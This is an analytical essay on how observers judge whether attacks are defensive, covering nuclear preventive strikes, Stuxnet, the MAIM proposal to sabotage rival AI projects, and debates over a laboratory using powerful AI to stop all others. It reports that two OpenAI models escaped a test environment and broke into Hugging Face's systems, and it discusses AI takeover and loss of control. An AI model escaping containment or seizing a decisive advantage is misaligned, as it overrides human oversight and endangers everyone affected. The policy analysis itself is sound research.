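Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, who answered Rosato in the same journal a year later, hold that states can and do learn about intent from behaviour, even if they never become certain. In Glaser's account, a rival's build-up can convince a state that the rival wants to expand for reasons other than security, and restraint can make that seem less likely. Kydd emphasises actions that an aggressor would lose too much by imitating. Yoder and Haynes tested his model as a laboratory game and found that such signals worked. However, players cooperated less often than the model predicted, and the result depended on how much they trusted each other at the start.

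Neither man thinks this learning is reliable. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) warns that governments can mistake insecurity for greed. He thinks President Obama did this when he responded to China's growing forces with the "pivot to Asia". The mistake is serious because deterrence, the standard response to a greedy state, may make an insecure state more afraid.

Yarhi-Milo's archival evidence is a problem for both sides. Leaders did not automatically assume the worst, although Mearsheimer says they should, and they put much effort into working out what the adversary wanted. But they seldom agreed on which costly actions were informative, which weakens Kydd and Glaser's case. The rest of the dispute is largely about how much confidence a state needs. Rosato's standard of near-certainty seems too strict for ordinary disputes, but a state would reasonably apply a similar one to a rival that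 might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Four attacks that the attackers called defensive

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel called the raid self-defence, arguing that Iraq had plenty of oil and wanted the reactor to make material for bombs, and that attacking after start-up would have spread radiation over Baghdad. Outsiders had little reason to accept this at the time. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had found no diversion of nuclear material. On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council also said that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection. The United States voted in favour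 and temporarily withheld a delivery of fighter aircraft, but the Council imposed no sanctions.

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor looked more justified after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The American Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, thanked the Israeli general who had commanded the air force in 1981. But the discovery is weaker support for Israel's case if the raid itself prompted the secret programme. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq had only been drifting towards a nuclear weapon before the raid, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret effort. Israel may have sincerely believed it was in danger and still increased that danger by attacking.

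Israel handled its next attack on a reactor differently. When its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007, it made no public claim, and it did not officially admit the attack until 2018. Syria complained that Israel had violated its airspace, denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site. Most governments, including Arab ones, said very little. American officials waited until April 2008 to publish their evidence, which included photographs from inside the building and a comparison with a North Korean reactor. They were highly confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

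The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 came with the most elaborate public case. The American government said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and might arm terrorists. On 5 February Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, played intercepted conversations to the Security Council and showed it satellite photographs and drawings of mobile biological laboratories. In early March, UN inspectors working in Iraq reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Britain, Spain, Australia and Poland supported the war, while France, Germany, Russia and China opposed it. The United States could not get enough votes for a resolution authorising force and invaded without one. American investigators later found no stockpiles, and the mobile laboratories proved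 to be an informant's invention. The investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam had hoped to resume work on weapons once sanctions were gone.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could have produced a nuclear weapon within months. The public evidence of Iran's capability was solid. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above what power stations need, and on 12 June its board found Iran in breach of its obligations. There was much less evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that it had not, and after the attack the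 IAEA's director said that he had no proof of a systematic effort to make one.

After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the Group of Seven (the United States and six allies) affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Russia, China and some twenty Arab and Muslim states condemned the attack. The strikes did not settle what Iran was planning, and they made it harder to find out, because Iran then restricted inspections. In November the International Atomic Energy Agency still could not account for Iran's enriched uranium. On 28 February 2026, during negotiations with Iran, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. Observers who had accepted in June that the aim was limited to nuclear sites now had reason to doubt it, though the aim may have grown after the first strikes succeeded.

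### Evidence or alignment

Protests against the raid on Syria were faint from the start in 2007, before anyone had published evidence, so the evidence published in 2008 cannot explain the muted reaction. Syria had few friends and something to hide, and because Israel kept quiet, other governments did not have to take a position on a defensive claim. The Security Council condemned Israel for bombing Osirak but had not condemned Iran, whose aircraft bombed the same site in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran. The attacker's identity was not the only reason for the difference, since Iran's raid did little damage and took place during an open war, but the reactor and the fear of an Iraqi bomb were the same in both cases.

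Japan's response in 2025 is clearer evidence that political alignment affects how governments judge intent. Its foreign minister strongly condemned Israel's attack on Iran on 13 June. Three days later, Japan joined a Group of Seven statement affirming Israel's right to defend itself, although little new information had emerged about either country's intentions.

Governments sometimes go against their alliances and rivalries. The United States voted to condemn Israel in 1981. France, Germany and Canada refused to join the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when inspectors there were contradicting their ally's claims. Saudi Arabia, a rival of Iran, condemned the attack on Iran in 2025, probably in part because it feared a war nearby. Four cases, three of them with Israel as the attacker, cannot establish how much weight governments give to evidence in general. But they suggest that an uncertain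 observer should take criticism from the attacker's ally, or support from the target's ally, much more seriously than condemnation from the attacker's enemy. The enemy would have condemned the attack anyway, so the observer learns almost nothing from its condemnation.

In all four cases, governments argued mostly about whether the target (Iraq, Syria or Iran) was building a weapon, and treated the answer as a judgement on the attacker. But an aggressor can also attack a real weapons programme, so proof that the danger existed shows only that a defensive motive was possible. Proving the danger will be harder for AI, because inspectors can identify enriched uranium from a few particles, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model would have escaped human control.

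Governments also tend to judge the other side's restraint by a different standard from their own. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes a 1967 truce in the Vietnam War during which American officials took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as proof of continued aggression, while the United States was itself sending in more troops and supplies. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, American leaders concluded that each side had read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint. Abbe thinks a delay of several months before the visit helped because it gave both governments time to clarify their motives. Governments would not have that time before an act of secret sabotage.

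Observers may also disagree about whose intentions to judge. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go better than any human. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. If Chinese officials also see AI companies as extensions of the state, a laboratory that disables a foreign project on its own initiative will have trouble convincing them that the American government was not involved, and evidence of the laboratory's good intentions will matter little to officials who are trying to judge the American government's.

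## Sabotage of a rival state's AI project

The best-known argument that sabotaging a rival's AI project can be defensive comes from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In March 2025 they predicted that leading states would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. If every leading state expected this, none would dare to try for a monopoly. They called this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect a devastating reply.

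MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the forecast is that great powers will fear for their survival and launch cyberattacks on foreign data centres, or even bomb the computing and energy infrastructure that a leading project needs. The advice is meant to make such attacks rarer and less dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rational states will escalate if they do not cooperate, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a doctrine.

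A saboteur may be acting defensively, out of fear that a rival could use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of one and endanger everyone, including the rival's own allies.

The clearest trigger for sabotage is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Hendrycks's example of thousands of AIs doing this. A state that detected a recursion would move up an escalation ladder, from small, hidden measures to large, open ones. MIRI, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, points out that a ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether the milder measures are enough.

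| Step | What the saboteur does | What the target is likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the project through informants or from inside its networks | Usually nothing; at most an intruder who may be watching, stealing or preparing an attack |
| Covert sabotage | Degrades a training run | A disappointing or failed run |
| Open cyberattack | Disables data centres or their power supply | An attack, probably with a suspect |
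| Physical strike | Destroys data centres or power plants | An act of war |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens things unrelated to AI | Pressure on the whole country |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed measures to keep the standoff stable. States would discuss the thresholds that would provoke sabotage and tie them to concrete security interests. They would build data centres in remote areas, so that a strike would kill few civilians, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Over time, inspections would supplement spying.

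### Self-defence or coercion

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND called the threat to sabotage a rival state's AI project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state pursuing total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive one, while the state threatening sabotage is trying to preserve a balance of power.

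The two sides are partly describing different things. "Unilateral and coercive" describes the form of the threat, in which one state decides alone and uses the prospect of harm to change another's behaviour. The target can observe this form but can infer little about motive from it, because states often defend themselves alone and by making threats. "Self-defence" describes the purpose of the threat, which would settle whether the intent is defensive or aggressive if the target could observe it.

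The failed training run in the earlier example looks the same to the target whether the saboteur feared domination or wanted to keep its own lead. Either saboteur might demand inspections, and either would say it was protecting the balance of power. They differ in their plans for their own AI projects, but the target probably cannot see those plans any better than the saboteur could see the target's.

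Hendrycks and Khoja's own argument makes a saboteur's stated motives harder to believe. They say American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Russia would then have no better reason to believe the United States if it said it had sabotaged a Russian project only to keep the balance. Hendrycks and Khoja also assume that the saboteur can recognise a bid for dominance, but a government might build the same project because it feared being second.

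Accounts of the proposal differ on whether the saboteur would also limit its own AI development. MIRI describes MAIM as limiting AI development at home and using the threat of sabotage to make rivals do the same. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), stresses that MAIM is only one part of a larger strategy. The other parts are keeping dangerous technology from spreading and "competitiveness", which he explains as ensuring that others do not reach superintelligence first. A Chinese official who read that strategy could reasonably suspect that an American saboteur meant to keep developing its own AI.

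Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Under MAD, each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither had reason to strike first. Under MAIM, the state that calls itself the defender strikes first, in response to a research project. An observer therefore could not treat the first strike as strong evidence of aggression, as they could in a nuclear exchange, and would have to judge how dangerous the research was.

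### The missing threshold

Nobody has an agreed test for which projects are dangerous. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why states will struggle to judge a rival's progress:

- **Poor indicators.** States can track chips, compute and data centres, but better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of all three. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.
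- **Speed.** A breakthrough may come and go before an intelligence service has understood it.
- **Dispersal.** Many laboratories work on leading models, some of them at several sites.
- **Spying.** The espionage that a state needs in order to follow a rival's progress could itself cause a crisis, partly because a spy who can monitor research can also steal it.

Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States concluding that China is surging ahead. To illustrate how common such mistakes could be, suppose that one in fifty large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that an intelligence service flags 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 18 real bids and 98 harmless projects, so about 84% of its alarms would be false. A sincere defender that attacked after every alarm would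 mostly hit harmless projects. The owners of those projects, knowing they were harmless, would naturally look for a hostile motive behind the attack.

MIRI sets three conditions for a useful red line. A rival must be unable to reach the dangerous result without crossing the line, and others must be able to detect the crossing and explain the line clearly in advance. Fully automated research is a poor red line because it comes so late that others may have little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between full automation and superintelligence. Even so, a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that the crucial role of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of this process.

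Drawing the line earlier, at research abilities, has problems too. MIRI notes that a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, so such a line would catch a lot of ordinary progress. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after its initial training. A foreign government would have to judge all this through spies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but MIRI finds this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, but MIRI compares that to blackmail, and it would look even less defensive.

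Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and many laws rely on words such as "reasonable". A vague threat can indeed frighten a rival, but vagueness makes it harder for an observer to tell whether sabotage is defensive. Laws like these work because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable, whereas under MAIM the saboteur would decide for itself whether the rival had gone too far.

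### Stuxnet

Covert sabotage is harder still to judge, because the target may not know that anyone attacked it. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that the owner of a failed military system may not know whether an adversary broke in or its own people made a mistake. He thinks this uncertainty could slightly favour peace if both sides were equally unsure of their systems, because starting any complex operation would be riskier.

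Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, shows how long sabotage can be mistaken for ordinary equipment failure. The worm took over the centrifuges' industrial controllers and occasionally made the rotors spin too fast or too slowly, while the plant's operators saw recordings of normal readings. Iran's centrifuges were an old design that often broke down anyway, so more breakdowns did not immediately point to an attack. International inspectors could see that Iran was replacing an unusual number of machines, but they could not see why.

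A security company in Belarus found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010 after a customer in Iran complained about computers that kept restarting. Researchers in several countries spent the following months working out what the code did. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially accepted responsibility, but David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that they had built the worm together. According to Sanger, the planners wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence, and American officials hoped the operation would dissuade Israel from bombing Iran.

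Once Stuxnet was exposed, outsiders could learn a good deal about its immediate aim. The worm had spread to roughly 100,000 computers, but it attacked only equipment set up like the centrifuges at Natanz. Outsiders could not determine the motive from the code. It might have been fear of an Iranian bomb or a wish to keep Iran weak. Iran treated the worm as an enemy attack, repaired the damage and went on to expand enrichment. In 2012 hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and others repeatedly knocked the websites of American banks offline. American officials blamed Iran for both, though nobody outside Iran can be sure how far the attacks were revenge for Stuxnet.

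The exposure also gave Iranian engineers a reason to suspect sabotage whenever something broke. After one proven attack, an AI laboratory would probably react the same way to every failed training run, including failures it had caused itself.

Two of Hendrycks and Khoja's arguments for MAIM are in tension. They write that it can deter whether or not anyone can attribute the sabotage, because developers will fear losing their projects either way. They also write that, if other communication fails, a state can escalate early to show a rival that it has crossed a line. But the rival will not get that message if its training run appears to have failed by accident. The saboteur could explain itself privately to the target, but third countries would still not know what had happened, and the target would have only the saboteur's word about its motive.

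A hidden attack on AI may also achieve less than its planners hope. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Developers watch training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy of the model if they notice interference. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Sabotage that only postpones a catastrophe is hard to justify as preventing one, and it is more obviously useful to a state that wants to develop powerful AI first.

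### What limited damage can show

A saboteur could try to make its intentions clearer by doing as little harm as possible. It could interrupt only the dangerous training run, leave the laboratory's other services alone and make sure the target could restore what it had lost. It could then stop its own comparable runs, accepting the same limit it had enforced on its rival. An aggressor that did this would give up the lead it wanted.

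Limited damage alone is fairly weak evidence of defensive intent. A delay of a few months may be all that an ambitious state needs, and keeping the damage small also lowers the risk of retaliation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game. When they play only once, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although cooperation would produce the most growth. If real states face similar incentives, even a state with no wish to dominate would sabotage its rival, so an observer could infer little about intent from the sabotage itself. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could arise once the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

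Investigators might learn more from what the intruder did inside the network. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that stolen models could keep a lagging state competitive, so an intruder that copied the target's best model before ruining the training run behaved like a competitor. The intruder might claim that it needed the copy to check how dangerous the model was, but it would then have to explain why it kept the copy.

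Accepting the same limit at home could be much stronger evidence of defensive intent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of defensive saboteurs and 40% of aggressive ones would keep the damage small and reversible. A rival that was 25% confident that the saboteur was defensive should become 33% confident after seeing such damage. Suppose also that half of the defensive saboteurs, but only 5% of the aggressive ones, would stop their own comparable training. If the rival can confirm that the saboteur has stopped, its confidence should rise from 33% to 83%. But if the saboteur could secretly continue, perhaps 35% of aggressive saboteurs would announce that they had stopped, and the announcement would raise the rival's confidence only to about 42%. Even 83% is below the 95% that a rival would need if trusting an aggressor were twenty times as harmful as resisting a defender.

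### When states are likely to attack

The 25% in that example is a starting belief, and observers need some basis for choosing one. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine when a state would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They conclude that such a war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

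Hendrycks and Khoja mostly have in mind a state that attacks to stop a rival's monopoly. If Burdette and Demelash are right, an attack is more likely to come from a state that already has AGI. Its claim to be protecting a balance of power would be hard to believe, though it might still sincerely fear what its rival would do with the technology. Observers should therefore ask early on which state was ahead. The answer is uncertain, but probably easier to find than the saboteur's motive.

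Clark (2025) quotes the RAND version of the analysis in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*. In that analysis, a state is most likely to attack when it expects a large shift in power to leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and believes that force can prevent this at an acceptable cost. The decision depends on the size and speed of the expected shift, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first state with AGI to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

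Most of these conditions concern beliefs, which outsiders can examine to some extent. If a government had spent years telling its parliament that a rival's AGI would be fatal, and had paid for protection against it, its claim to be afraid would be more credible than if it first raised the danger on the day of the attack. But evidence of fear would not rule out ambition, since a government may have both motives.

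Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that nuclear powers would go to war over AI. National leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that China might prefer to let the United States go first and then copy it, which would make sabotage counterproductive.

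### Three ways to avert an attack

One of Mueller's three approaches to discouraging preventive attacks is to *protect and preempt*, which means making attacks unlikely to succeed. A state can hide or harden its data centres, intercept attacks and keep spare capacity. It pays for most of this in advance, and a determined attacker will look for whatever is left unprotected. If an attack is very cheap, as some cyberattacks are, even a small chance of success may make it worthwhile. Mueller also includes strikes on the adversary's means of attack in this approach, so a state that says it is protecting itself may also be planning to strike first.

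A state can also *threaten and respond*, using the threat of retaliation to deter attacks. This works only if the attacker believes that the victim will identify it and carry out the threat, and neither is certain when an attack is small or ambiguous. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its weaker programme in exchange for damage to the leader's.

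Under *reassure and reward*, a state tries to make peace more attractive than attack. It could share technology, open its projects to outsiders, or leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable so that rivals could punish it if it misbehaved. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly. When a state's words and actions conflict, rivals will believe the actions, and even restraint may not change their impressions much.

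These approaches can work against one another. A state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. Openness may reduce suspicion, but it also shows an attacker what to aim at. The forces that a state needs for retaliation can also start a war, and a state caught sabotaging a rival confirms the rival's fears. The same conflict affects where to put data centres. Mueller notes that a state can strengthen its threats by placing likely targets near civilians, because a strike there would be more likely to escalate. MAIM's supporters want data centres far from civilians so that limited strikes remain possible. An observer who sees a data centre in a desert cannot tell whether its owner chose the site to accept vulnerability or because the land was cheap.

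Mueller thinks some measures avoid these conflicts. The best example is the ability to trace covert attacks to whoever carried them out, which makes retaliation more credible without threatening a state that does not attack. This ability would also help third countries if the victim shared enough of its evidence for them to check.

### Riding out an attack

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to absorb attacks and other shocks on the way to AGI. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it down. Mazarr recommends a similar approach with more emphasis on reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress,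 and each would protect its infrastructure and society against AI-related threats. He accepts that promises alone would not be enough because the two countries trust each other too little.

A state that prepares to survive an attack, for example by building a spare data centre, is easier to recognise as defensive than one that sabotages a rival. The spare data centre does not damage anyone else's, and a rival watching its construction does not have to work out who attacked whom, or why. If the builder turns out to have hostile plans, the rival still has its own AI project. Trusting the builder is therefore less risky than trusting a saboteur, so a rival can trust the builder on weaker evidence.

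Hendrycks and Khoja are more suspicious of protection. They want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and they argue that a state has amply confirmed its belligerence if it hardens its project while refusing transparency and negotiation, even after intermediate escalations. In that scenario, the refusal is probably stronger evidence of belligerence than the hardening. Inferring belligerence from protection alone would repeat the mistake that drives the security dilemma, where states take each other's defensive measures as signs of aggression.

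Still, a rival might reasonably worry. Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American technological progress, so the United States would continue towards AGI while becoming harder to stop. By Burdette and Demelash's reasoning, resilience makes an attack less attractive once it is in place. But a rival that had been counting on sabotage as a last resort would see that option disappearing, and might attack before the protection was complete.

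Resilience measures also differ in how they look from outside. Mazarr's list includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure. A buried training centre, for example, protects the project that a rival fears most and leaves the rival less sure how far the work has progressed. The means to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces might include weapons that could support an attack. Backup power for hospitals and better security for water systems are much less ambiguous, because they help a country survive an attack without bringing it closer to superintelligence.

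## One laboratory using its AI to stop all others

Like a government, a private laboratory could sabotage its rivals. If it were the first to build a very powerful AI, it could use that AI to stop every other AI project in the world, including those in its own country. Writers on AI safety call such an action a *pivotal act*, an idea that comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Outside observers would find the intent hard to judge, because even a laboratory that sincerely wanted to save everyone would have to act against them by force and without warning.

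### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky explained many of his ideas on the reference site Arbital. Its entry *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict because people seeking money for ordinary research have an incentive to present it as decisive. Curing cancer would not count. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad. Slowing the deal by 1% would not be pivotal, but raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would. Some candidate pivotal acts are not attacks, such as enhancing human intelligence far beyond today's best minds, or copying researchers' minds into fast computers so that they have time to work out how to make AI safe.

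Under this definition, an action is pivotal only if it turns out well, which nobody can know when it is taken. An observer who sees every rival's chips fail at the same time cannot tell whether the laboratory has prevented a global catastrophe or taken power for itself.

The best-known example is "burn all GPUs" from *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), in which an AI builds microscopic machines to find and destroy the chips used to train AI. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not advocate this. He offered it as a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need to stop everyone else, and used it to test proposals for making AI safe, because a proposal that worked only for much weaker AIs would not solve the problem. He added that all known pivotal acts were politically unacceptable and would probably remain so. Outsiders therefore have to judge the idea without knowing what its supporters would do.

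### The argument and the steps its critics reject

Two other AI safety researchers disputed the argument. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) continued a case against it that he had begun earlier that year. Christiano (2022) replied to Yudkowsky point by point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compared Yudkowsky's claims with four years of progress. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* is more sympathetic to his argument and examines the conditions under which his conclusion follows.

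| Step in the argument | Yudkowsky's reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Several groups will be able to build dangerous AI | Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving; two years after the first group can destroy the world, five more can | Critch accepts that other projects would be dangerous |
| At least one will be careless | In 2022 the leaders of some large developers openly disdained talk of safety | Critch accepts this too |
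| Persuasion will be too slow | If the big developers hold back, smaller ones still catch up | *Reevaluating AGI Ruin* rejects this: governments could hold AI back for more than two years |
| Only a very powerful AI can stop the others | If a weak one were enough, people could already do the job without it | Christiano rejects this: many smaller contributions add up |
| A careful group must therefore act first | Nobody else will do it in time | Critch rejects this: the group can enlist outsiders |

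On persuasion, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin* points out that the resources needed to train a leading model have grown exponentially since 2022, and that the industry depends on the close cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. Governments that were serious about stopping such an industry could do so. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had denied only that a delay could last, not that one was possible. Yudkowsky now campaigns for governments to act. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that he would count nothing less than an effective international treaty shutting AI down as a success.

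*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that if several groups can build dangerous AI, whether someone must strike first depends on what a war between powerful AIs would be like. A first strike is necessary only if the decisive weapon is cheap or easy to hide, and either attack beats defence or a small edge in intelligence beats a large edge in resources. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but they are expensive and conspicuous enough for governments to limit their spread. The essay concludes that the conditions for a first strike probably hold, because an attacker can choose the kind of attack the defender is worst at stopping. A reader replied that Russia could also choose how to attack Ukraine and still failed to overwhelm it.

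### Critch's case against having the intention

Critch agrees that humanity may need to change course drastically, but he objects to one laboratory planning to force the change. He argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out.

The plan requires the laboratory to employ people willing to hack competitors, destroy their hardware or threaten them. A chief executive who hires such people has to wonder whether one of them will take a copy of the AI and use it against the company in pursuit of a different idea of the greater good. As the team grows, its members know one another less well, and anyone who doubts the plan looks like a possible traitor. If the AI works, the staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, at the time when they most need to be careful.

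Other developers will hear about a laboratory's plan to stop them, since employees change jobs. They will have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and to rush to build a powerful AI first. According to Critch, a laboratory that plans to burn the world's GPUs makes others afraid that it will destroy the world by mistake. The laboratory has therefore started a security dilemma, even if its motives are good.

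Critch calls his alternative a pivotal process. A laboratory on the way to very powerful AI will develop other surprising abilities first, and it can demonstrate them to neutral, influential people who had not believed in them. Those people can then help to regulate AI. Critch also accepts that humanity should have some way to disable hardware in an emergency, provided that AI laboratories do not control it. For example, he imagines several states and companies each building part of a network that would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down computers running rogue AI.

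Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such plans are scary. He is right that sharing out the work does not remove the coercion, but it would make the plan easier to judge from outside, because governments would have to debate it, pay for it and build it on their own territory, and any of them could pull out.

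Another reply to Critch defends open discussion of pivotal acts. If people treat the topic as shameful, those who believe in such acts will keep quiet, and a laboratory might rush into a plan that nobody had examined. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to learn which laboratories were considering a pivotal act.

### Whether demonstrated danger moves governments

Yudkowsky also challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be much easier. In this research, scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expanded on the point. He argued that the world had not banned the research despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations, and that AI should be harder to ban because its dangers are less familiar and there is far more money in it.

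The comparison is a fair warning, but governments have not ignored the danger from viruses. The United States suspended funding for some of this research from 2014 to 2017, and President Trump ordered a new suspension in 2025. Governments also have a stronger motive to act on AI, since a machine that could overthrow a state directly threatens the people who run that state. In 2023 Wentworth conceded that events had counted somewhat against his view, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more capable AI.

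The events of 2026 give Critch more support. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Soon afterwards, in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down if necessary. The government had already restricted models because of what they could do. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another.

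So demonstrated capabilities can move a government to act within months, but it is much less clear whether they can produce a lasting international limit. Nolan says the American restrictions have few rules and little transparency, and many who signed the letter do not want a pause now. Two members of Congress have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, but introducing a bill is a small step. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that they believe would work technically if states adopted it today, but they say the political will does not yet exist.

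### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thinks AI could take power from humanity irreversibly, and that an agreement not to build it would be difficult. But he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks safe AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow, even if none of these contributions is decisive alone.

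Many of Yudkowsky's examples require a laboratory to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then use it for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano also objects that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and that states would be correct to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a secret takeover would be and how forcefully governments would respond. Persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gives it a higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

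Yudkowsky answers that small contributions do not stop a careless developer six months later. Much depends on whether AI improves gradually enough for the contributions to accumulate. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin* judged in the spring of 2026 that progress had so far matched Christiano's forecasts better than Yudkowsky's. That is some evidence for Christiano's approach, though a gradual start does not rule out a sudden jump later.

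### Surprise and reassurance

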